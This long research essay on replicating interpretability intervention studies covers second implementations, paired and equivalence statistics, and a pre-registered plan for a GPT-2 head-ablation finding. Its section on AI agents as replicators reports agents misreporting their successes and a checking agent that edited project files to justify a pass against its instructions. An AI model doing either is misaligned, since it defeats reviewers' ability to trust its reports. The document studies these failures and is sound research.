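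ROME shows why the extra errors can be worth accepting. Copying the program line by line would have reproduced its mismatched keys and the same collapses. A team working only from the published formula would have written the correct version and seen no collapses. It would still have had to work out which program was wrong, but it would have known from the disagreement that there was a problem to investigate.

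The rows can also mislead, because they mostly describe who writes the code and what that person can see. A stranger who rebuilds an ablation from the text will probably still load the same weights through transformers and run them in PyTorch. If the fault is in the model code, this rebuild is no more likely to catch it than a re-run. For a finding about Zamba2 on long prompts, the original author could learn more than the stranger by correcting the faulty lines and running everything else again. The best choice depends on where an error is most likely, so a replication needs different model code if the architecture is new and a different person writing the code if the intervention is unusual.

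Someone who plans to use two of these methods should start with the more independent one, because a replicator who has read the original code can no longer do a blind rebuild.

### Can an AI agent supply the second implementation?

Few people have weeks to spend on somebody else's finding, so an AI agent that could rebuild it for a few dollars would be very useful. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how often agents manage this across machine learning in general. They took 100 papers from a leading conference, NeurIPS 2025, fixed one result from each in advance, and gave four agents one attempt per paper. The best agent's success rate fell as the authors released less:

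| What the authors released | Best agent's successes |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Agents therefore did best where the replication was least independent. Of the 73 successful attempts across all four agents, at least 58 ran the original paper's main program. The groups contain different papers, so difficulty may explain part of the decline. None of the agents used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, and the best current systems would probably do better. An attempt cost about $12 on average, or $66 for each confirmed success.

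The most common failure, in 76 of 400 attempts, was a sound attempt that missed the target number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these were the agent's fault, because no human repeated the experiments on the same machines. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method but never checked any part of it against the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 9 it repeated a number that came with the authors' files.

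The agents both overreported and underreported their successes. Together they claimed 128, but a separate model that audited the logs found only 73. One agent claimed 43 when the audit found 10, and another claimed 19 when the audit found 27. A researcher who uses an agent to replicate a finding needs its logs and outputs as well as its conclusion.

Another problem in interpretability is that an agent may have learned the answer in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out by experiment what each component does. Its answers often agreed with the human researchers' explanations. But when Haklay's team asked Claude about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by layer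 and number and described their roles. The agent had never mentioned during its experiments that it recognised the task.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so it was not answering from memory alone. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed. This could mean that the agent found the pattern despite the noise or that it filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

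An agent's disagreement with a paper is also hard to interpret. Earlier work had described head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent did not consistently find this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the agent's description may have been the better one.

Even if memory played no part, this would be a weak second implementation. The researchers supplied the list of components, and all the agent's tools ran through TransformerLens. An error in that library would have affected every experiment the agent designed.

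Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a blind rebuild in *Mechanist*. They gave three AI systems the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and blocked access to the papers and their code. Human experts scored the researchers' own system, Mechanist, between 83% and 92% on four aspects of its work, including experimental design and execution. These scores measure how well it did the experiments, not the share of claims it confirmed.

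Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and one of its failures matters for replication. In an experiment that required a particular method for finding a steering direction, Mechanist used that method, but Claude Code substituted a different one. Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist calibrated the strength on separate data. Changing the method changes the estimand, so the result no longer tests the original number, whether or not the two agree. An agent that sees only a one-sentence claim has to make many such choices.

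Agents look more useful for checks that take less work, such as rerunning existing code. Bai and colleagues built an agent that runs a project's code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and then compares its results with the reported ones. They tried it on 10 human-written code repositories and 20 projects by AI research agents. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, and 51 that they had missed. It took about an hour for a human-written project and usually less than half an hour for the others. When it could read the material but not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

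Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates the problem, because the checklist also penalised redundant code, and the research agents had often fixed an error a few steps later. But some failures did affect the conclusions. In a study of how GPT-2 small predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Another project claimed strong support for a circuit even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

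In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

In *RECLAIM*, the successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment. This check can conflict with keeping a rebuild blind, because an agent that can see the published effect size may keep adjusting its code until its result matches, and may reproduce the original mistake along with the number. One way to avoid this is to give the agent a number that the claim doesn't depend on. For Huang's study, that could be the intact model's 99.5% accuracy on the copying task. Matching it would show that the agent had loaded the right model and built the prompts correctly. The effects of removing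 heads would stay hidden until the agent had committed to its own results.

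## If two implementations disagree, what does the disagreement show?

A disagreement can come from a bug, a vague description of the method, rounding, a difference between the models, or the choice of prompts. Sometimes two results seem to disagree only because one passed a significance test and the other didn't.

### "Significant here, not significant there"

Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.08 nats in the original program and by 0.04 in a second program, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the estimates come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.042, so the gap of 0.04 is smaller than one standard error. The results therefore don't show a failure to replicate, even though the first effect is 2.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.008) and the second is only 1.3 (p = 0.18).

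Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, warn against this mistake. It can occur even when p-values are far apart, not only when they fall just on either side of an arbitrary threshold, as 4.9% and 5.1% do. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most readers would call strong evidence and no evidence. The two results are only 1.5 standard errors apart, or 1.1 after allowing for the noise in both.

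Cut-offs can exaggerate the differences between implementations. Bowring, Nichols and Maumet (2021), in *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results*, ran the same brain scans through different software. Two of their analyses produced maps that correlated at 0.93, yet one analysis marked two regions as less active and the other marked none. Lists of "top heads" can mislead in the same way, so comparing effect sizes is better.

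### Comparing prompt by prompt

Now suppose that two programs run on the same 100 prompts and find effects of 0.41 and 0.35 nats, each with a standard error of 0.03. Treated as separate samples, they look compatible. But those standard errors mostly reflect the fact that removing the head hurts some prompts more than others, and both programs had the same prompts. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting first and averaging afterwards. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

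paired standard error = (standard deviation of the per-prompt differences) / √(number of prompts)

If the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the result changes completely:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As separate samples | 0.06 | 0.042 | 1.4 |
| Paired | 0.06 | 0.010 | 6 |

Pairing helps this much because the two programs' effects have a correlation of about 0.94 across prompts. It would not help if the effects were uncorrelated.

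*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable if their scores are treated as separate samples, and by 8 points if the scores are paired by problem. Pairing the scores and averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging matters for ablation studies that score generated answers, because in most of the comparisons Wang measured, variation between repeated answers added more noise than the choice of questions.

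Studies that score fixed text have almost none of that variation. If both programs are deterministic, 0.06 is the exact difference on these 100 prompts, and the standard error describes how much it might change on other prompts of the same kind. A single prompt that differs by 0.10 nats, when rounding can explain only 0.00001, is enough to show that the programs compute different things, without a significance test. The averages could match even if every prompt differed, provided half the differences were +0.10 and half were −0.10.

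The standard error can be too small if the prompts are built from a few templates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practicable, with a clustered version for questions that come in related groups. If the 100 prompts come from ten templates, then in the worst case the difference is identical for every prompt from the same template, and there are only ten independent values. The standard error rises to 0.10/√10, or 0.032, and the difference of 0.06 is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

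### How large a difference matters

A real difference between implementations can be too small to undermine the original claim. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test whether it is. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then run two one-sided tests to rule out differences above the margin and below minus the margin. With a margin of 0.10, the paired difference of 0.06 passes both tests because it is four standard errors below the upper limit and sixteen above the lower one.

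Combining this with the ordinary test for a difference gives four possible outcomes:

| | 95% interval excludes zero | 95% interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval lies inside the margin | Real difference, too small to matter | Agreement |
| 90% interval extends past the margin | Real difference, perhaps large enough to matter | Too little data to decide |

The example with 100 independent prompts belongs in the top left cell. With ten templates it moves to the bottom right, because the 90% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.118 and the 95% interval includes zero. Without the margin, a researcher might have read the ten-template result as agreement. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result.

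Lakens suggests that researchers with no theory to guide them set the margin at the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. A claim about a component usually provides a better basis for choosing the margin. Huang's five heads had an effect of 0.412 nats, against 0.029 for random heads, so a second result of 0.35 would still support that claim, and a margin of 0.10 would be reasonable. The same margin would be too wide for a ranking whose neighbouring heads differ by 0.01. Both teams have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the results count as agreeing.

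Passing the test means that the disagreement doesn't undermine the claim, but either program could still contain an error. Whatever caused a gap of 0.06 on this head could cause a much larger one on another, so the cause is still worth finding.

### Swapping one layer at a time

The easiest first step is to run the unmodified model in both programs. If the log-probabilities differ by more than rounding error, the intervention code can't be the only cause of the disagreement. If they match, the model code could still be a cause, because two versions of a model can make the same predictions from different internal values.

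The next step is to build hybrids. Continuing the invented example, the original program combines model code 1 with intervention code 1, and the second implementation combines model code 2 with intervention code 2. Two further runs fill in the grid:

| | Intervention code 1 | Intervention code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model code 1 | 0.41 (original) | 0.36 |
| Model code 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 (second implementation) |

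Changing the intervention code lowers the effect by 0.05 in both rows, and changing the model code lowers it by 0.01 in both columns. The intervention code accounts for five-sixths of the gap, so the search for the cause should start there.

The grid could also have shown 0.41 in three cells and 0.35 only in the last, where both parts are new. Neither replacement alone would then change the result. That can happen when intervention code written for one version of a library runs on another. A researcher who replaced the original's parts one at a time would see no effect from either and wrongly rule out both as causes of the gap.

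Testing every combination of the five layers would take 32 runs. Replacing the layers one after another, until the original has become the second implementation, takes four hybrids. If a single layer causes the disagreement, replacing about half of the remaining candidate layers each time finds it with at most three hybrids.

Bowring and colleagues used the one-after-another method on three brain-scan datasets, building 59 analyses from three software packages so that neighbouring analyses differed in one step. The step that mattered most differed between datasets. It was the model of the brain's response to an event in a gambling task, the noise model in a task about false beliefs, and the group-level statistics in an eye-movement task. In the false-belief data, changing the response model had so little effect that the two resulting maps correlated at 0.99. A diagnosis from one experiment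 may therefore not apply to another, even with the same two programs.

Some hybrids of the software packages were impossible to build because one package's noise model would not run inside another. Interpretability researchers will face the same obstacle when a fused kernel leaves no place to attach a hook.

Swapping locates the difference but does not show which version is right, and Bowring and colleagues had no gold standard to check against. Researchers who study neural networks can often settle the question by working out by hand what zeroing a head should do in a network with two heads, then checking which program gives that answer.

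### Five verdicts

Each possible verdict needs its own evidence:

| Verdict | What the researcher sees | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in one program | The gap follows one layer and persists in FP32 | That program fails a test with a known answer |
| An underspecified method | The gap follows a choice that the paper leaves open | Both programs pass such tests, and the gap closes when they make the same choice |
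| An effect near the rounding floor | Changing only the batch size moves the result about as much | The gap nearly disappears in FP32 |
| A different function | The unmodified models already give different probabilities | The gap follows the weights file when all the code is the same |
| Sampling noise | The programs used different prompts or generated their own text | The gap disappears when both score the same fixed text |

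A disagreement can have more than one cause. In the grid above, a bug might explain the 0.05, and a legitimate difference in how the libraries store the weights might explain the 0.01.

The error may be in the original program, even though people naturally suspect the second one first because it is newer and fewer people have used it. In the case of ROME, a careful team that implemented the published formula and saw no collapses could easily have mistakenly concluded that its own version was wrong.

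### When both programs are right

Two teams can also publish different lists of heads without either being wrong, because more than one set of heads can produce the effect. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) documents such a case in Mamba-2, a state-space model. Each of its heads has a gate that controls how strongly a new token overwrites the model's running state. Some gates react strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks or the marker that opens a text.

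They selected the reacting heads in two ways. Set A contains heads whose gates respond to the opening marker but not to line breaks, punctuation or ordinary words. Set B contains the heads with the highest activation. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the sets share only 13 of 254 heads. Jiang and Zhang then silenced each set's output and measured how much worse the model predicted two things: the first eight tokens after the opening marker, and line breaks. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, beyond that caused by silencing random sets of the same size:

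| Model and target | Set A | Set B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets pass the usual test in every row. A team that used only one selection rule would have had good evidence for its list, and would have been wrong only if it claimed that the list was the only circuit.

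The two sets overlap little, but the last two columns weaken the case for two separate circuits. In three of the four rows, one set's unshared heads do no more damage than random heads. For the first tokens in the larger model, for example, set B's effect comes almost entirely from the 13 heads it shares with set A. Both sets' unshared heads clearly matter only for line breaks in the larger model. Still, at least one set's unshared heads have a clear effect in every row, so the shared heads don't explain everything.

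The same study contains a disagreement that depends on where the intervention acts. Silencing the output of the set A heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, while interfering with the gate signal that had identified those heads changed it by at most 0.16. One team could therefore report that these heads are essential and another that they hardly matter, even though both had intervened on the same heads. The gate result is also narrower than it looks, because the Mamba-2 intervention removes only the part of the gate signal that depends on the input. A learned constant remains, so the gate keeps working at a fixed setting. In Mamba-1, the intervention with the same name also removes the constant, and it raised the loss on the first tokens by 1.7 to 3.0 nats. Because the interventions differ, the two architectures may differ less than those figures imply.

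Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trace such cases to overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a later layer answers correctly if it receives a signal from either head A or head B. The model still works with A alone and with B alone, so two teams looking for the smallest sufficient circuit could report different heads and both be right. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. Their analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. In the two-head example, a different intervention plays that role. Removing head A alone leaves the answer correct, which shows that A is not the only route.

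Jiang and Zhang recommend a similar check for any list of components chosen by a single rule. The researcher makes a second list using a different rule, then ablates the components found only in the first list and those found only in the second. This took two extra ablation runs in their study. They expect the problem mainly where many channels share one gate, and they saw no comparable structure in four transformers from the Pythia family. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

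### Stating what a claim assumes

If a paper says only that "these heads perform the task", it is unclear whether a second list of heads contradicts it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to settle this in advance. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which an experiment supports the causal claim that the authors draw from it. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, Lin and Liu name three:

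- The circuit includes every route through which the model solves the task.
- Patching doesn't switch on a parallel route that is normally inactive.
- The gap between the two names' logits captures the behaviour of interest.

Some researchers ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. If a paper lists the assumption that only one set of heads produces an effect, a second implementation that finds a different but equally effective set would contradict that assumption but not the measured ablation effect.

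Their evidence that papers omit this is suggestive. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They picked these papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't know whether the main text had one.

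Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate. The sections also would not help resolve many of the disagreements between implementations, which come from unstated replacement values, hook positions or averaging rules. Authors need to state these details too, and they are easier to check.

### A finding that reproduced on two models and weakened on a third

Failure on a new model is a different kind of disagreement, and two studies of the same finding show how to tell the two kinds apart. Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat the false answer or recall the true one, and GPT-2 small usually repeats the false one. They found two attention heads, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, that work against copying. Multiplying these heads' attention to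 the false answer by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. This step strengthens the heads instead of removing them, although some later work calls it an ablation.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repaired and reused the original code, and reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, where switching off the one head that strongly favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

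The weak result on Llama doesn't count against the finding on GPT-2. Dotsinski and colleagues first obtained the expected result on the original models, so a general fault in their intervention code is unlikely to explain it. If they had tested only Llama, nobody could have told a broken program from a real difference between models. They suggest that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that their method of finding heads may miss the important ones. That method, the logit lens, reads intermediate values as if they were the model's final output, and other researchers have found it unreliable in some models. The Llama code could also contain an error of its own, though there is no evidence of one.

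Dotsinski and colleagues also found a problem with the original data. Ortu and colleagues had reported using only prompts that the model completes correctly when there is no false statement. In fact, 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met this condition, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts did. The finding still held after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, with the intervention raising GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

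Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, re-ran the original experiments on the unfiltered prompts and got an increase from 4.1% to 50.3%. Their 50% and Dotsinski and colleagues' 46% come from the same intervention on the same model, but from different prompts and different ways of counting. Campregher and colleagues divided by all 10,000 prompts, while Dotsinski and colleagues left out prompts on which the model gave neither answer. Leaving those prompts out had a much larger effect when Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question. The intervention then produced true answers on 94% of the prompts they counted but 64% of all 4,329 prompts, because the model gave neither answer on about 1,400.

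Both teams found that the effect depends heavily on the type of prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contains the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and on only 23% of the others. The heads can therefore let the model copy the right word from the subject, which doesn't require recalling a fact.

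Their most useful test separated two explanations that predict the same result on the original prompts. The heads might suppress statements that the model considers false, as Ortu and colleagues suggested, or copying of any kind. Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer. Strengthening the heads then reduced GPT-2's accuracy to below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because strengthening random heads by factors of up to 10 had left it copying as before on the original prompts. The original numbers reproduced well, but this test supports the explanation that the heads suppress copying of any kind over the one Ortu and colleagues suggested.

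Campregher and colleagues also found that an earlier method was not fully described. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened similar heads in Pythia-1.4B and never got more than 20% true answers. They did not state whether they had changed the heads' attention to every position or only to the false answer. Campregher and colleagues infer from the lower figure that they changed it everywhere. That may be right, but the earlier study also used a different model and a different dataset, about countries' capitals, and either could have lowered the figure. Running both versions of the intervention on Pythia-1.4B with the original prompts would show which one produces the reported result.

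The two reproductions are not independent of each other. Both teams worked at the University of Amsterdam, and they share a co-author. Both also started from Ortu and colleagues' code and used TransformerLens, so a fault in that code could have survived in both reproductions.

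## How should a replication of an intervention study be designed?

A good replication gives an interpretable result whether or not the two programs agree. Achieving this depends mostly on what the researcher decides before seeing the effect.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim as a quantity. Write down the component, the intervention, the replacement value, the token positions, the prompts, the measure and the range of results that would support the claim. The phrase "these five heads matter" leaves a second team to guess whether to remove the heads together or one at a time. Huang removed them one at a time and averaged the five effects. A team that removed all five at once would get a different number without having found an error.

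2. Compare the untouched models layer by layer. Run both programs on the same prompts with no intervention, and compare the residual stream after each layer as well as the final probabilities. The first layer that differs is the place to look for a fault. Without this step, a researcher may blame the intervention for an error in the model code. Ryan Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, made a similar check on final outputs. GPT-2 small, run through Kim's own evaluation code, got the same scores on eight standard tasks as in the public program lm-eval, to the last printed digit.

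3. Run controls with known answers. A no-op control must have no effect beyond rounding, and in Ryan Kim's study it never moved the loss by more than 0.0001 nats. A positive control must produce an effect. The no-op control catches code that changes something it shouldn't, and the positive control catches an experiment that can't detect anything, as with the Falcon-H1 models whose output didn't depend on the input.

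4. Choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, luck inflates the effects of whichever heads come out on top. A replicator who tests heads that somebody else has already named needs only the test set.

5. Add matched controls, because removing almost anything does some damage. Three of Huang's five heads are in layer 0, so each layer-matched draw replaces them with three of that layer's nine other heads. If the draws could include the chosen heads, those heads would enter their own control group and make the difference look smaller.

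6. Freeze the predictions and the pass rule in a dated public file before measuring the effect.

7. Change one layer of the implementation at a time, then all of them together. Single changes locate the cause of a disagreement, and the complete change can expose faults that appear only in combination. Whoever writes the fully independent program should finish it before reading the original code, even though it runs last. If the model is expensive to run, it makes sense to run the complete rebuild first and try single changes only if it disagrees.

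8. Report every run, including the failures. Suppose that a wrong program has a 5% chance of matching the published result by luck. A team that tries ten such programs independently has a 40% chance of getting at least one match, and a reader who sees only that match can't tell.

Ryan Kim's study shows why the rules should be fixed before the effects are measured. Kim removed three heads from each of several small language models and measured the damage to copying, then did the same with control heads that had similar attention patterns. In one model, 65 of 100 control draws did at least as much damage as the chosen heads. After Kim excluded first-layer heads from the controls, none of the 100 did. The exclusion is defensible, since every later layer depends on the first, but Kim reports adding it after measuring the effects. A reader who saw only the second result would think the evidence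 much stronger than it is.

### One claim from start to finish

Huang's result makes a convenient test case because the model is small and the description is unusually complete. Huang claims that in GPT-2 small, zeroing one of five heads at every token position lowers the log-probability of the copied word by 0.412 nats, averaged over the heads and prompts. The heads are 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11. Each prompt consists of four random words, a full stop, and the first three words again.

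A second implementation could replace all five layers:

| Layer | Original | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | GPT-2 small from Hugging Face | OpenAI's original TensorFlow checkpoint |
| Model code | transformers 4.57.3 | A forward pass written from scratch |
| Arithmetic and hardware | PyTorch 2.8.0 on an Apple M5 processor | JAX, Google's numerical library, in full FP32 on an NVIDIA GPU under Linux |
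| Intervention code | Hook on the input of the output matrix | 144 multipliers, one per head |
| Measurement code | Huang's scoring and control draws | New scoring and control draws |

The new program multiplies each head's output by 1 to keep the head or by 0 to remove it, just before applying the output matrix, so it needs no hooks. The replicator could also use TransformerLens as the separate model code, provided they load the raw weights.

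Comparing the original model and the reimplementation layer by layer, before any intervention, would catch the most likely coding mistakes. For example, GPT-2 uses an approximate form of GELU, the non-linear function in its MLP layers. If a programmer uses the exact form instead, the values differ slightly from the first MLP onwards, but the predictions still look sensible.

The positive control removes all 144 heads, so the model's prediction can depend only on the last word and its position. Two prompts of equal length that end in the same word must then give identical probabilities, and accuracy must fall sharply from 99.5%. The misplaced hook that Huang found would pass this test, because zeroing all twelve slices after the output matrix also blocks everything that attention carries. A second test detects the error by calculating one head's contribution separately (its output multiplied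 by its own block of the matrix) and checking that removing the head subtracts exactly that vector from the layer's output.

The experiment then needs two sets of prompts. One is the original 100 held-out prompts, supplied as text, because a random seed may produce different prompts in another library. The other is 1,000 new prompts made from the same pool of words. The frozen file would contain three predictions:

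- On the original prompts, the two programs' effects differ by at most 0.001 nats for every head and prompt. That is about 80 times the typical FP32 rounding error that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in another small model, so a larger gap probably has another cause.
- On the new prompts, the 90% interval for the average effect lies between 0.312 and 0.512, a margin of 0.10 either side of the published value.
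- On the new prompts, the five heads have a larger average effect than at least 99% of 1,000 random draws and 99% of 1,000 layer-matched draws.

A thousand prompts are enough. The published interval of 0.353 to 0.474 implies that the effect has a standard deviation of about 0.31 across prompts, so an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. If the effect is the same on both sets of prompts, sampling noise would make the second prediction fail about 1% of the time.

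The replicator also writes the published sentence for each outcome in advance. If more than one row applies, the lowest one takes precedence:

| Outcome | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| All three predictions hold | "An independent program reproduced the effect of removing these five heads, and the average on new prompts was X nats." |
| Only the range on new prompts fails | "The two programs agree, but the average effect on new prompts was X nats, which is not clearly within 0.10 of the published value." |
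| The programs differ, but the heads still beat the controls | "Removing these heads hurts copying more than removing control heads, but the programs disagree about the size of the effect. The cause is Y, or unknown." |
| The heads do not beat the controls in the new program | "A program that passed its control tests did not reproduce the finding. The cause is Y, or unknown." |
| The new program fails a control | "The replication failed its own checks and provides no evidence about the claim." |

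The fallback "or unknown" follows *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding document of the group now called Second Look Research. The group treats a replication as no more trustworthy than the original paper. It plans to contact the authors when something doesn't work. If nobody finds the cause, it will publish what it tried and state that the implications are unclear.

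After re-running the original and before rebuilding everything, a replication should change one part at a time. The weights file, hardware, intervention code and measurement code can each change alone, but the model code has to change together with the intervention code because a hook is written for a particular place in a particular program. Including the re-run and the complete rebuild, that makes seven runs. Huang's full pipeline took 199 seconds on a laptop with 200 examples per task and 429 seconds with 500, so 1,000 would probably take about 14 minutes. At that speed, all seven runs would take less than two hours.

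More prompts would not settle whether the heads matter to copying in particular. When Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to addition, most random sets of five heads gave differences between −0.130 and 0.163 nats. Much of that spread probably reflects real differences between heads, which more prompts can't remove. A better test would replace addition with a task that GPT-2 small can do.

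### Grading sign, size, ranking and mechanism

A replication should grade each of these separately, because a single verdict of "replicated" doesn't show which of them held. Ryan Kim trained most of the main models twice, from different random seeds, and judges replication by sign and size. An effect counts as replicated if it has the same sign in both copies and the larger effect is at most 1.5 times the smaller.

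The table applies the rule to an experiment in which Kim removed the three heads that attend most strongly to the previous token and measured the rise in loss on words the model could have copied. The Two-tower and Sequential designs store context in one stack of layers and predict the next word in another. The numbers show how many layers are in each stack.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Ratio | Size replicated? |
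|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.276 | 0.324 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Sequential 12+12 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Two-tower 12+12 | 0.072 | 0.118 | 1.64 | No |
| Two-tower 6+6 | 0.202 | 0.101 | 2.00 | No |
| Sequential 6+6 | 0.273 | 0.131 | 2.08 | No |

All five pass on sign, but only two pass on size. Readers can see this only in the appendix because the main results average the two seeds.

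The rule suits retrained networks, whose weights differ, but it is far too lenient for a second implementation on the same weights, where it would accept anything from 0.275 to 0.618 as a match for Huang's 0.412. It is also unsuitable for effects near zero. Effects of 0.002 and 0.004 nats fail because their ratio is 2, although the difference is trivial. Removing control heads from the two copies of Sequential 6+6 changed the loss by 0.015 and −0.001, which fails because the signs differ, even though both values are negligible. Using an absolute tolerance alongside the ratio would fix the problem near zero.

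Neither sign nor size is enough to grade a ranking. Suppose two programs measure three heads:

| Head | First program | Second program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Every head passes the 1.5 rule and the averages are identical, but the order is reversed. The ranking also changed between two sets of trained models when Ryan Kim corrupted the text and then restored a single head's output. In the first set, this recovered 0.50 of the lost signal in Sequential 6+6 and only 0.10 in Two-tower 12+12, the lowest of the four split models. In the second set, Two-tower 12+12 recovered the most, 0.37, and Sequential 6+6 recovered 0.23. Kim rightly declined to rank the models on this evidence.

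When comparing rankings, a replicator should measure both the rank correlation over all the heads and the number of heads that the two top lists share. In Chen, Kuo and Ou's quantisation results, about a quarter of the top heads changed even though the rank correlation was 0.98, so the correlation alone isn't enough. Two top-five lists drawn at random from 144 heads would share 0.17 heads on average, so three shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. If heads near the cut-off differ by less than the measurement noise, the replicator should report a tie instead of counting a swap as a failure.

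A claim about mechanism needs a separate experiment with its own prediction. Huang ranks causal claims in five levels: correlation, decodability (whether one can read the information out of a component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The claim about the five heads is at the third level, intervention effect. A replication of that result should not be graded on mechanism, because Huang claimed none. If a later paper claimed that one of these heads finds the earlier copy of a word, a replicator would have to test where the head attends and whether blocking that attention stops the copying.

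### What the original paper has to release

None of this works if the second team has to guess. For an intervention study, the minimum is roughly this:

| What to release | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model revision and a hash of the weights file | The teams study different weights |
| Versions of all libraries, including optional kernels | The same script edits something else or runs different model code |
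| Exact hook point, such as "input of `c_proj`, channels 64h to 64h + 63, all positions" for head h | The second team edits the wrong numbers |
| Replacement value, and the prompts behind any average | The teams remove different information |
| The prompts as text and tokens, marked as selection or test | A difference in prompts looks like a difference in code |
| Number format, batch size and processor | Nobody can estimate the rounding floor |
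| Results for every prompt and every component | Paired comparisons and rankings become impossible |
| Control results, and the date of any exclusion | Later choices look like predictions |

Huang meets much of this standard, recording the software environment, model revisions, file hashes and random seeds, and including tests of the hook with the code. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues are trying a "live paper" in which every number in the text links to a command that reproduces it. These links make a re-run very easy and would help a second team find the code behind a disputed number, but running the command does not independently check that code.

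Releasing code doesn't remove the need for a full written description, because the two can differ. Second Look Research found such a difference when it rebuilt a study of adversarial attacks on toy classifiers. In one setting, the paper reported that the classifier resisted 87.2% of attacks, while the released code gave 97.0% and the rebuild gave 70.5%. The rebuild used a stronger attack that the paper described but the released code left out. All three versions still showed the study's main trend, that classifiers became easier to attack as they packed more features into the same space.

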